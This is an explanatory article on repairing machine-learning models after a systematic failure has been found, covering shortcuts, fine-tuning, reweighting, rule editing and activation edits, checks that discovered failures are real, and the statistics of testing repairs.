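# Repairing a model after a systematic failure has been found: editing, augmentation and reweighting

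## What repairing a model means

Model repair means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it stops making a particular kind of mistake without getting worse at what it already did well. Most of the research concerns neural networks. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers, called weights, that an automatic training procedure has set, so engineers have no faulty line of code to correct. They have to use other methods, such as training the model on new examples or calculating a change to some of the weights, and they can find out how widely a repair affects the model's behaviour only by testing it.

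In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) gathered real pictures of vehicles on snowy roads, which are rare in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An image classifier trained on ImageNet made errors on these pictures across several classes of vehicle. Suppose an engineer has ten such pictures that the classifier gets wrong, and adjusts the model until it gets all ten right. The model may now recognise vehicles in snow generally, including vehicles and kinds of snow that none of the ten pictures show, or it may have learned something peculiar to those ten, in which case it will probably get an eleventh wrong. The engineer can't tell which has happened from the ten pictures alone.

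Each of the ten pictures is a *failure case*, a single input on which the model errs. Vehicles in snow are a *failure mode*, a describable kind of input on which the model errs far more often than usual. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, require the probability of failure on inputs from a topic t to be much greater than the probability of failure on inputs in general. The kind of input must be describable so that people can collect fresh examples and check whether the pattern holds. A high failure rate on the errors already found is not enough, because any handful of errors has a failure rate of 100%.

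A *repair* is any change to a trained model, its data or its use made to remove a failure mode, and the *repair set* is the set of examples used to make it. A repair that corrects those examples but leaves the model failing on new cases of the same mode is an *instance patch*. In *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022) set two goals for a repair: the model should improve on the collected failures and on similar future ones, and it should keep its accuracy on everything else. An instance patch does not meet the first goal. New errors on inputs the model used to get right are *collateral damage*, and a repair has good *locality* to the extent that it leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged.

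Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) report an experiment similar to the story of the ten pictures in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. Their network read handwritten digits with 96.5% accuracy, but only 19.5% when artificial fog covered the images. They paired ten clean digits with their foggy copies and wanted the network to classify correctly both images in each pair and every strength of fog in between. One of their methods mathematically guarantees this by finding the smallest sufficient change to a single layer. On 10,000 foggy test digits, networks repaired this way reached 50% or 52% accuracy, depending on the layer. Ordinary further training on points from the same ten pairs reached 47% with one choice of settings and 24% with another, which also cut accuracy on clean digits by 56 percentage points. With a hundred pairs, the best result was 79.5%, still well below the accuracy on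 clean digits. A perfect score on the repair set can therefore accompany almost no repair of the failure mode, a partial repair, or considerable damage to the network's other abilities. Most real repairs seem to fall somewhere between an instance patch and a complete repair.

There are several ways to find failure modes. People can search for them, as volunteers did in the study by Gao and colleagues when they found that a commercial object detector from Google missed stop signs partly hidden by snow. Other methods group a model's errors by what they have in common, as *CB-SLICE* (2026) does, or use an image generator to produce new test pictures. Researchers also attack models with recognisable features. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) uses such attacks to diagnose flaws in image classifiers, and *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste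 Attacks* (2022) pastes one natural image into another to provoke a chosen misclassification.

### Shortcuts, and how an average hides them

A common source of failure modes is the training objective itself. *Standard training*, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the weights θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

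Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its correct label, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example counts equally. The sum doesn't specify how the model should arrive at its answers, so the model can lower the loss by using any cue that correlates with the label.

A *shortcut*, or spurious correlation, is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, traces shortcuts to two origins. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time near water, for example, so a classifier can go by the scenery instead of the bird. Others come from how the dataset was assembled, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The difference matters for repair because a better collection process could remove the signatures, but more photographs of birds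 in their natural surroundings would reproduce the link with water. According to the survey, models tend to rely on a shortcut when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant features.

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for the purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of one set of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A *group* is a subset of the data with a particular combination of label and cue. Here the label is the type of bird and the cue is the background, so there are four groups. *ExMap* (2024) lists the number of training images in each.

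| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy of a rule that looks only at the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

(Readers who go to the literature may meet the same counts in the wrong order. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, attach 3,498 to waterbirds on water. But Sagawa and colleagues give 56 as the number of waterbirds on land, and the 95-to-5 split then fixes the rest.)

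The last column of the table shows how average accuracy can mislead. A rule that answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95%, without using any information about birds. It is wrong on every image in two of the four groups. A classifier that failed only on waterbirds on land, and failed on all of them, would score 98.8%. *Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, is zero in both cases.

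Real models are less extreme, but the pattern is the same. A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. If that group was the waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the training data, its errors lowered the average by less than half a percentage point (40% of 1.2%). The average also depends on the mix of data used to compute it. Here, each group is weighted by its share of the training data. The test set has equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water, so on a plain count of test images the background rule's accuracy would drop from 95% to 50%.

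The same network had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had fitted the exceptions individually and still failed on a large share of new ones. This is the same problem as with an instance patch, but here it arose during training, without anyone attempting a repair. The survey's proposed explanation is that a large network has enough capacity to memorise the examples the shortcut gets wrong, so it can reduce its loss without learning much about birds.

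Text models show the same gap. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nothing" appear more often in contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues measured 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% on the worst group. Such figures shift with the details of training. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues got 74.9% worst-group accuracy from standard training, well above the earlier 60.0%, so a repair's gain means little unless the baseline comes from the same experiment.

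Worst-group accuracy is only indirect evidence of whether the shortcut has gone. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) measured reliance more directly, in an image classifier that depended on a meaningless marker. The researchers added the marker to 9,000 test images and counted how often the prediction changed. It changed for 33.5% of images, against 1.2% in a comparable clean model. After an update with 50 relevant counterexamples, accuracy on the affected class, automobiles, rose from 48.3% to 80.5%, but adding the marker still changed about 10% of predictions, roughly eight times the clean model's rate. The update had reduced the model's reliance on the marker without removing it, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

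### Features, the last layer and fine-tuning

This kind of failure can be in different parts of a network. Most classifiers have a long series of layers, called the *feature extractor*, that turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, the feature vector z. A final layer then computes a score for each class as Wz + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. In the bird example, some features may respond to the shape of a beak and others to water, and W sets how much each counts towards "waterbird".

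A classifier that relies on the background might lack usable features for the bird itself, or it might have them and give them too little weight. The two faults would produce similar errors but need different repairs. Replacing the last layer, a tiny part of the network, could be enough if the features are there but underweighted, but no choice of that layer's weights W would help if the network lacks them.

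The most familiar way to change a trained network is *fine-tuning*. Training resumes from the existing weights, usually on a much smaller dataset, and each step adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on those examples. The engineer may let all layers change or only some of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that fine-tuning takes less computation than training from scratch and does not need the original training data, which may be private or lost. The drawback is that only the small dataset determines the updates, so unless someone adds a constraint, nothing prevents the network's behaviour on other inputs from changing.

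It is also hard to predict what a network will learn from the new examples. Santurkar and colleagues ask whether a classifier fine-tuned on cars with wooden wheels would then recognise a scooter or a truck with wooden wheels. It might, or it might learn only that wooden wheels mean "car", which would be a new shortcut.

### Sorting repairs by what they change

The literature has no settled way to classify repairs. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) classifies them by stage, separating changes to the data, changes during training and changes afterwards. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) divides them only into data-centric and model-centric methods, while *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) classifies them by how much retraining they need. Fine-tuning a biased model on reweighted examples, for instance, is data-centric in one scheme and post-training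 in another. It seems more useful to classify repairs by what the engineer changes directly: the data, the weight each example carries in training, the network's weights, or its activations while it runs. These categories overlap somewhat, because new data or a new weighting has an effect only once training has changed the network's weights too.

An engineer can repair a model by changing its training data, for example by adding pictures of vehicles in snow or waterbirds on land. The engineer can also add *counterfactual pairs*. Each pair consists of an example and a minimally changed copy, where the change either flips the correct label or alters a cue that should make no difference, such as the background behind a bird. Other methods remove data. Tanno and colleagues search the training set for the examples that contributed most to a failure, for instance because they are mislabelled, and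 then erase their influence from the model. All of these methods specify the desired behaviour indirectly, through examples, and rely on the model to learn the intended rule in training.

**Reweighting** leaves the dataset as it is but replaces the plain average loss in standard training with a weighted one. A common choice is to weight each example by the inverse of its group's frequency. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land would then count as much as about 62 landbirds on land (3,498 ÷ 56), and each group would have the same total influence. Group DRO, a related method, adjusts the weights during training to favour the group with the highest loss. Both methods need someone to have identified the shortcut and labelled the examples accordingly. They also rely heavily on the few examples in the rare group, and extra weight helps little if the network memorises those 56 images.

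Some repairs change the network's weights. These include fine-tuning, retraining only the last layer, and rule editing, which calculates a change to one layer so that the network processes one concept as it already processes another. Santurkar and colleagues tried rule editing on the snow failure, using a single picture of a police van in which they had covered the road with snow texture. Making the network treat snowy road as ordinary road reduced errors on several other classes of vehicle, while fine-tuning on the same picture did not help. This suggests that the choice of method can determine whether a repair extends beyond its repair set, though fine-tuning normally uses more than one example. Later editing methods have also been tested on snowy scenes, including the one in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025).

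A repair can change a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes for a particular input, while the model runs and without changing its weights. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe a well-known shortcut in skin-cancer detection. Sticking plasters appear mostly next to benign lesions in the training images, so a model learns to treat a plaster as a sign that the lesion is harmless. One can estimate a direction h along which activations from images with plasters differ from those from images without them. In the simplest version, with h of length one, the repair replaces each activation vector a with a − (h·a)h, which removes the component of a along h. The later layers then receive less information about the plaster.

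This is quick and needs no retraining, but h may encode more than the plaster. Pahde and colleagues note that a model's representation of lesion colour can overlap with that of natural skin tone, so subtracting one would damage the other. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) tries to limit this damage by making the directions for different concepts more independent. *Reactive Model Correction* applies the subtraction only under specific conditions, so that other inputs pass through unchanged. Both refinements leave the original weights unchanged, so the shortcut is still in the network and the old errors will return if someone switches the correction off.

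## Checking that the failure is real and is one failure

A search for failures typically ends with a set of similar errors and a phrase that seems to describe them, such as "stop signs partly hidden by snow". That phrase is a hypothesis until someone tests it on new cases. The pattern may be a coincidence, or it may be real but badly described, in which case a repair based on the phrase will miss the fault.

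### Patterns that shrink on fresh cases

A search for failures tries many descriptions and keeps the most striking, so it easily turns up coincidences. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) gives an example from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered 56 of 115 questions about documents correctly. One analysis used part of the set to compare error rates for 34 yes/no properties of the questions. Twenty properties showed a difference of at least ten percentage points. The difference least consistent with chance was for questions with text dense in names, which had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest. Chance would produce so large a difference less than 1% of the time if only one property were tested, but 28% of the time after correction for testing 34. On the held-out questions, the difference shrank to 5 points.

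Their procedure, JANUS, has two steps. It first shuffles each property's yes/no labels among the examples many times to see how large a difference chance can produce, and keeps only the properties whose real differences stand out from the shuffled ones. It then recomputes the difference on held-back examples, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least ten points. On two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed none of the properties tested, although SliceLine, a program that searches combinations of properties, had found groups of questions with error rates of up to 93%. The JANUS result is weak evidence that no pattern exists, because in simulations with samples this small, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time.

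### Descriptions that miss the fault

People may misdescribe a cluster of errors even when the cluster is not due to chance. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students and a model that detected objects such as giraffes and broccoli in everyday photographs. Each student saw the top 20 images from each of 12 clusters and wrote down what kind of image the model seemed to fail on. Some clusters came from Domino or PlaneSpot, two methods that group images by their features and the model's errors. The rest were random samples of errors.

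The researchers then looked for photographs that matched each description. They ranked candidates with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, as Gao and colleagues had done in their testing tool AdaVision, and checked the matches by hand. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy on a comparison sample of the same object. Of the 136 descriptions with enough matches, 51% were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, and only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. These rates may be somewhat too high, since the matching photographs came from the same pool that the methods had clustered.

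Descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot clusters were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the images. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions. This is probably because these methods look for errors. If a model detects most giraffes standing beside zebras but misses a few, a method can gather the misses into a cluster that anyone would call "giraffes with zebras", even though the model generally does well on such pictures. The three students who saw each cluster also gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of clusters.

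The choice of fresh images also affects whether a failure appears real. Depending on how Johnson and colleagues retrieved the photographs and what they compared them with, the share of correct descriptions ranged from 37% to 68%. CLIP seems to rank clear, typical views highly. The model found the broccoli in 88% of the photographs that CLIP ranked as the best match for "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. A real failure can therefore look false if the test images are easy. Gathering the comparison sample in the same way reduces this problem.

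Newer methods often propose descriptions first and then look for errors that match. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on real mistakes by object detectors. Experts defined 21 kinds of failure, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person, and annotators labelled the examples. A method's score for each kind was the share of its ten top-ranked examples that belonged to that kind. The average scores were 0.28 for FACTS, a clustering method; 0.63 for HiBug2, which searches combinations of descriptive tags; and 0.73 for the researchers' own method. The researchers also built the benchmark and had to adapt FACTS from whole images to objects, so the ranking deserves some caution. Older benchmarks can also be too easy. Domino scored a perfect 1.00 on Waterbirds but about 0.25 on NICO++, a more varied set of photographs.

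Zhang and colleagues also check each description by scoring how strongly every example fits it and asking whether errors become more frequent as the fit improves. "Very distant cars", a plausible weakness for a detector, failed this check, and there were too few examples of "cars occluded severely by trees" to decide. Their rule uses the steepest trend in any stretch of the ranked examples. This again picks the most striking of many results, so the check doesn't replace a test on fresh images.

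A description can also be too broad. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges a language model's test questions in a tree of skills and sub-skills. It reports a skill as a weakness only if accuracy is significantly low on that skill and on each of its immediate sub-skills that has enough questions. This avoids reporting "algebra" as the weakness when a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at basic operations, even though its average on algebra may be low. *ProbeLLM* (2026) marks the edge of a failure mode with control cases, which are similar inputs that the model handles correctly.

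### Whether the errors share a fault

An accurate description of a failure can still cover several faults. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) imagine a hip-fracture detector that moves to a new hospital. It may fail on some X-rays because it relied on a signal from the old hospital's scanner, and on others because its training data contained no similar patients. They call a group of errors coherent if they are "wrong for the same reason". Several descriptions can also refer to one fault. In a test with planted difficulties, Repantis and colleagues confirmed five descriptions of higher error rates, and all five involved questions that needed a long chain of lookups.

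Henn, Sakamoto and colleagues (2021), in *A Principled Approach to Failure Analysis and Model Repairment*, turn the matter into an experiment: repair one group of errors and see which others improve. They call each proposed group a failure type, Fᵢ, and split it into a training part and a test part. Let Mᵢ be the model after fine-tuning on the training part of Fᵢ, and let m(Mᵢ, Fⱼ) be its accuracy on the test part of Fⱼ. Then

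Learnability: L(Fᵢ) = m(Mᵢ, Fᵢ)

Independence: I(Fᵢ) = the average, over all j ≠ i, of m(Mᵢ, Fᵢ) − m(Mᵢ, Fⱼ)

The original model got all of these cases wrong, so every accuracy starts at zero. If fine-tuning on type A brings accuracy to 0.9 on fresh cases of A, 0.2 on B and 0.4 on C, then A has a learnability of 0.9 and an independence of ((0.9 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.4))/2 = 0.6. High learnability means one change fixes most cases of the type. Independence near zero means repairing one type helps the others about as much, so the division between them is probably arbitrary.

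Both scores need a safeguard because a model can "repair" a failure type that contains only malignant tissue by calling everything malignant. The compatibility constraint prevents this by including failures and previously correct cases in equal proportions in the repair set, and by stopping training when accuracy on held-out correct cases falls below 0.9.

Henn and colleagues cluster the errors by their gradients to find types that score well. A gradient has one number for each weight, showing how the loss on an input would change if that weight changed slightly. Errors with similar gradients need similar corrections. They compress each gradient to ten numbers and run k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. They try between three and ten clusters and keep the number that separates the errors best.

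For the last layer, Wang and colleagues derive a formula that shows what makes two gradients similar. Their dot product, which is large when they point the same way, equals

[(y − p)·(y′ − p′)] × (z·z′)

where z and z′ are the feature vectors of the two inputs, y and y′ mark their correct classes, and p and p′ are the predicted probabilities. The product is large when the model makes the same kind of mistake on inputs that it represents in a similar way.

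Henn and colleagues tested these ideas on two medical tasks: telling malignant from benign tissue in small images of colorectal samples, and finding catheters in ultrasound images of pigs' hearts. Their average scores were as follows.

| How the errors were divided | Tissue: learnability | Tissue: independence | Catheters: learnability | Catheters: independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
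| False positives and false negatives | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Tissue type | 0.92 | 0.58 | – | – |
| Clinicians' labels for the image | – | – | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Anatomical location | – | – | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Clusters of features | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Clusters of gradients | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.48 |

Random groups had almost no independence, as expected. On catheters, gradient clusters did about as well as the clinicians' labels, because the 0.02 gap in independence was much smaller than the reported spread of 0.16 to 0.18. The clusters also picked out a difficulty the clinicians already knew about, catheters close to the ultrasound probe, where the image is noisy. On tissue, the clusters split errors on one type of cancerous tissue into two groups that needed fairly different repairs. One group was darker and less textured than the other.

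High independence doesn't guarantee a meaningful division, though. Separating false positives from false negatives gave the highest independence on tissue. Its two scores are equal, so repairing one kind of error fixed none of the other. A model can correct false positives just by answering "benign" more often, which won't help it find cancers it missed. Gradient clusters also have an advantage in this test because fine-tuning follows gradients, as Henn and colleagues acknowledge. The scores show which errors belong together when fine-tuning is the repair, and another repair method might group them differently.

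*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) describes a smaller experiment of the same kind. Fine-tuning an image classifier on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears raised its accuracy on that group from 0.500 to 0.875. Accuracy rose slightly, from 0.840 to 0.862, on other error groups that shared one of those attributes, and fell from 0.829 to 0.791 on groups that shared neither. The overlapping groups may therefore share a weakness, though this was a single trial and the changes on the other groups were small.

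### What repairing each type did to the rest

Henn and colleagues then compared several repairs. The table gives accuracy on fresh cases, with a range across the eight failure types for tissue and the six for catheters. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is training that discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier learning.

| Examples used for the repair | Tissue: failure types | Tissue: previously correct | Tissue: all | Catheters: failure types | Catheters: previously correct | Catheters: all |
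|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| One failure type | 0.92–1.00 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.64–0.99 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| One failure type and correct cases | 0.88–0.99 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.67–0.97 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| All failure types | 0.40–0.87 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.28–0.90 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| All failure types, with EWC | 0.34–0.85 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.26–0.94 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| All failure types and correct cases | 0.25–0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.39–0.82 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

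On tissue, eight separate models were each fine-tuned on one failure type together with correct cases, which raised accuracy on that type from zero to between 0.88 and 0.99. When a single model was fine-tuned on all eight types and the correct cases, accuracy on the types reached only 0.25 to 0.80. Henn and colleagues suggest that the types compete during training, so it may be better to repair the most important ones first.

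After training on all the failures and no correct cases, the model had an accuracy of 0.19 on tissue images it used to get right, where random guessing would score about 0.5. In a task with two classes, a model can perfectly fit a set made up only of its own errors by reversing every answer, and that seems to be roughly what this one learned. EWC raised the accuracy only to 0.27.

The joint repair with correct cases lowered overall accuracy on tissue from 0.91 to 0.88 but raised it on catheters from 0.59 to 0.78. The original error rate, e, can account for the difference:

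overall accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy on previously correct cases + e × accuracy on previous failures

Out of every 100 tissue images, the original model got 91 right and 9 wrong. The repaired model kept 90% of the 91, or about 82, so it would have needed to fix all nine errors to match the original's accuracy. It fixed about six. Out of every 100 catheter images, the original model got 59 right and 41 wrong. The repair lost about 8 of the 59 but fixed about 27 of the 41. The compatibility constraint's 10% tolerance for lost correct cases is therefore very loose for a model that is already 91% accurate. A repair that lowers overall accuracy could still be worthwhile if it removes the dangerous errors, such as missed cancers.

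### What to have in hand before repairing

The engineer needs a description precise enough that two people would sort new inputs the same way. For the description "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues specified that the picture had to include a person, and food in either the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. The engineer also needs to measure the failure rate on fresh inputs that fit the description and compare it with the rate on similar inputs that don't.

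The third requirement is a guess at the cause. Chen and colleagues distinguish problems with the training data, such as rare cases and shortcuts, from inherent difficulties, such as small or hidden objects. Adding examples is a natural remedy for rare cases, but it can't restore detail missing from a blurred image.

For text, one can test whether a model relies on a suspected cue by editing the cue out and seeing whether the prediction changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) did this with two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI. Of ten cues that correlated with the labels in the training data, nine affected BERT and six affected RoBERTa. A pairing of "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, yet neither model relied on it. In two collections of reviews labelled as positive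 or negative, none of the 13 cues that could be tested affected BERT. Repairing the model against such cues in one collection left its accuracy almost unchanged, at about 92%. The edits sometimes removed several cues at once, so a change in the prediction may overstate the effect of any one of them.

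## Designing the test before making the repair

It is better to collect the test cases before making the repair, set them aside, and decide in advance what result would count as success. An engineer who designs the test after seeing the repaired model may unintentionally choose cases that the model now handles well, or may have already put every known failure into the repair set and have none left to test on.

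*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a test of this kind. A language model with 27 billion weights worked out a repair for a damaged copy of itself, using only mathematics problems in text. The researchers wanted to know whether the repair would also restore the copy's ability to solve problems with images. They fixed the procedure beforehand, so they couldn't choose the comparison to suit the result. They wrote the analysis code before they had any answers and ran it once. The damaged copy solved 7.3% of 600 image problems, the repaired copy solved 70.2%, and the undamaged model solved 84.3%.

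### Cases at increasing distance from the repair set

A thorough repair improves the model on a wider range of cases than an instance patch does. A useful test therefore has several sets of cases, each less like the repair set than the one before. The table shows what these sets might be for a repair made with photographs of cars in snow.

| Test cases | Example | Likely explanation if the repair fails here but worked on the row above |
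|---|---|---|
| Repair set | The photographs used for the repair | (The method could not fit its own examples) |
| Fresh cases from the same source | Other cars in snow, from the same website | The repair is an instance patch |
| Another source or style | Cars in snow filmed by a dashboard camera, or in a different kind of snow | The model learned something particular to the source, such as a style of photography |
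| Other classes | Buses and motorcycles in snow | The model learned to answer "car" when it detects snow |
| An added disturbance | Blurred pictures of vehicles in snow | The improvement depends on details that blur removes |

These explanations are likely but not certain. For example, blur makes most pictures harder to classify, so the engineer should also blur pictures of vehicles on clear roads and compare the two drops in accuracy.

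Testing a repair on other classes can change which method looks better. Santurkar and colleagues altered one concept in many photographs, for instance by giving vehicles wooden wheels, and repaired classifiers with a few altered images from a single class. Both fine-tuning and rule editing corrected many errors in that class, even when the test images had a different wood texture, so a test limited to that class would have made the two methods look similar. In other classes, fine-tuning typically caused more errors than it fixed, while rule editing often cut errors by more than 20 percentage points with three examples.

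The repair set is the weakest test, but sometimes it is the only one available. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an image classifier with up to 752 photographs that classifiers commonly get wrong. Their method could make the network classify all of them correctly, but the photographs shared no feature that would define a failure mode, so there was no way to collect similar new ones for testing.

A repair can also do badly on the repair set but well on new cases of the same failure. In another experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions and sometimes broke a safety rule. The repair set included many situations that the network already handled correctly. Fine-tuning raised the number of errors on a sample of this set from 3 to 181, yet it corrected 5,250 of 5,466 new violations of the rule. It also introduced errors in 650 of another 5,466 situations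 that the network had handled correctly. Their own method corrected slightly fewer violations, 5,176, but introduced no errors in those situations.

The engineer also needs separate cases for choosing settings, such as which layer to change. Santurkar and colleagues used 30% of their altered images for this and kept the other 70% for the final test. In the experiment with 752 photographs, Sotoudeh and Thakur reported the result for the layer whose repair reduced accuracy on ordinary images the least, and measured that reduction on the same images. This probably makes the damage look a little smaller than it would on new images.

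### What the repair should leave alone

Control cases should test for the damage a particular repair is most likely to do. Gao and colleagues found that an image classifier often mistook lemons beside a cup of tea for consommé, a clear soup. A model could learn to avoid this mistake by never answering "consommé", so they added pictures of consommé to the test. Average accuracy on the 19 contrasting topics they chose this way was 91.3% before the repair and 91.9% after.

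For the snow repair, Santurkar and colleagues checked 246 ImageNet test photographs that contained snow, since a model edited to treat snow as road might no longer recognise a ski slope. Accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three photographs. They also repaired CLIP, which called many household objects "iPod" when they carried a paper label with that word. Fine-tuning removed many of these errors, but the model then did worse on real iPods, or began to link the word "iPod" with the object in the repair image. Testing only household objects with paper labels could have missed both problems.

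The test should also include other known failure modes, such as those found in the same search or a second shortcut like the one built into the UrbanCars dataset. In *AR2*, Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025) made a separate repaired model for each of 15 kinds of image corruption, including noise, fog and blur, and tested each model on the other 14 kinds, giving 210 combinations. On CIFAR-10-C, a dataset of small images, the repair increased the error in only 7 combinations, six of which involved the model repaired for low contrast. The repair increased the error more often on ImageNet-C, in 72 combinations, though by less than one point on average.

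Overall accuracy belongs in the test too, but it may barely change when a repair worsens performance on a rare kind of input. For language models, *PatchBench* (2026) tests for damage on prompts related to the one that produced the harmful answer. A fixed list of controls covers only the damage that someone thought of, so the engineer can also rerun the original search on the repaired model. Gao and colleagues searched and repaired only once, so they could not say what a second search would have found.

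### Counting the errors corrected

Santurkar and colleagues measure a repair by the share of errors it removes:

fraction of errors corrected = (errors before − errors after) / errors before

If a model makes 20 errors on a test set before the repair and 11 after it, the fraction of errors corrected is (20 − 11)/20 = 45%. The count includes only images that the model classified correctly before the images were altered, because a repair for wooden wheels can't be expected to fix a mistake that has nothing to do with the wheels.

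The fraction is negative when a repair breaks more cases than it fixes. If the 20 errors became 30, it would be −50%. Large negative values are easy to get when the model made few errors before the repair, since going from 2 errors to 8 gives −300%. The fraction can be negative only if the test set includes cases the model used to get right. If the set contains only old failures, the worst possible score is zero, and the test can't detect damage to other cases of the same mode.

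A high fraction doesn't show that the failure images caused the improvement. Any further training changes a model, and new images may help just because they come from the same website as the test images. The engineer therefore needs a comparison model that has had the same amount of training on generic data. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of their classifier on 600 images from 30 failure modes in six classes, such as lemons and brooms, and another copy on 600 ordinary pictures of the same classes. The table gives each copy's accuracy in per cent.

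| Test images | Before | After generic images | After failure images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh cases of the failure modes, same source | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| Fresh cases of the failure modes, from Google | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| Contrasting control topics | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| ImageNet, all classes | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| The six classes in five other datasets | 78.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |

On fresh cases from the same source, the failure images raised accuracy by 18.6 points and corrected 68% of errors, but generic images alone raised it by 9.9 points and corrected 36%. Only the 8.7-point difference is good evidence that the failure images taught the model something extra. On the five other datasets, that difference was just 1.9 points.

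Generic images may have helped partly because in every failure the model missed one of the six objects. A model that has become more likely to answer "lemon" will miss fewer lemons, whether or not it has learned anything about tea. The drop on the control topics after generic training fits this explanation but is too small to confirm it.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose a repaired model makes no errors on 50 fresh cases. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.058. The test therefore rules out only failure rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence. For n cases without a failure, this limit is approximately 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends doing the same calculation at other confidence levels for early medical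 trials. At 99% confidence, the limit for 50 cases is 8.8%.

When a test finds no failures, the standard error is zero, so the usual textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would imply that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such approximations for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, offers an exact interval. For 50 cases without a failure, its upper end is 7.1%, slightly higher than the one-sided limit of 5.8% because a two-sided interval divides the 5% risk of error between its two ends.

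All these figures are valid only if the cases are independent examples of the failure mode. An engineer learns little more from fifty frames of one video of a snowy road than from a single frame.

A comparison of the model before and after the repair should use the same cases for both versions. Suppose that on 100 cases the repair fixes 12 errors and breaks 3 correct answers, so that accuracy rises from 80% to 89%. The 85 cases on which the two versions agree don't help to decide which is better. If the repair made no real difference, each of the 15 changed cases would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like the toss of a coin. The probability of three or fewer breaks is

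(1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ = 0.018

Doubling this probability, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives p ≈ 0.035, the two-sided p-value of the exact McNemar test. The result is fragile, since one more broken case would raise p to 0.077. The p-value also depends on the mix of fixes and breaks behind the net gain. Nine fixes and no breaks give p ≈ 0.004, while 30 fixes and 21 breaks give p ≈ 0.26, although the net gain is nine in both cases.

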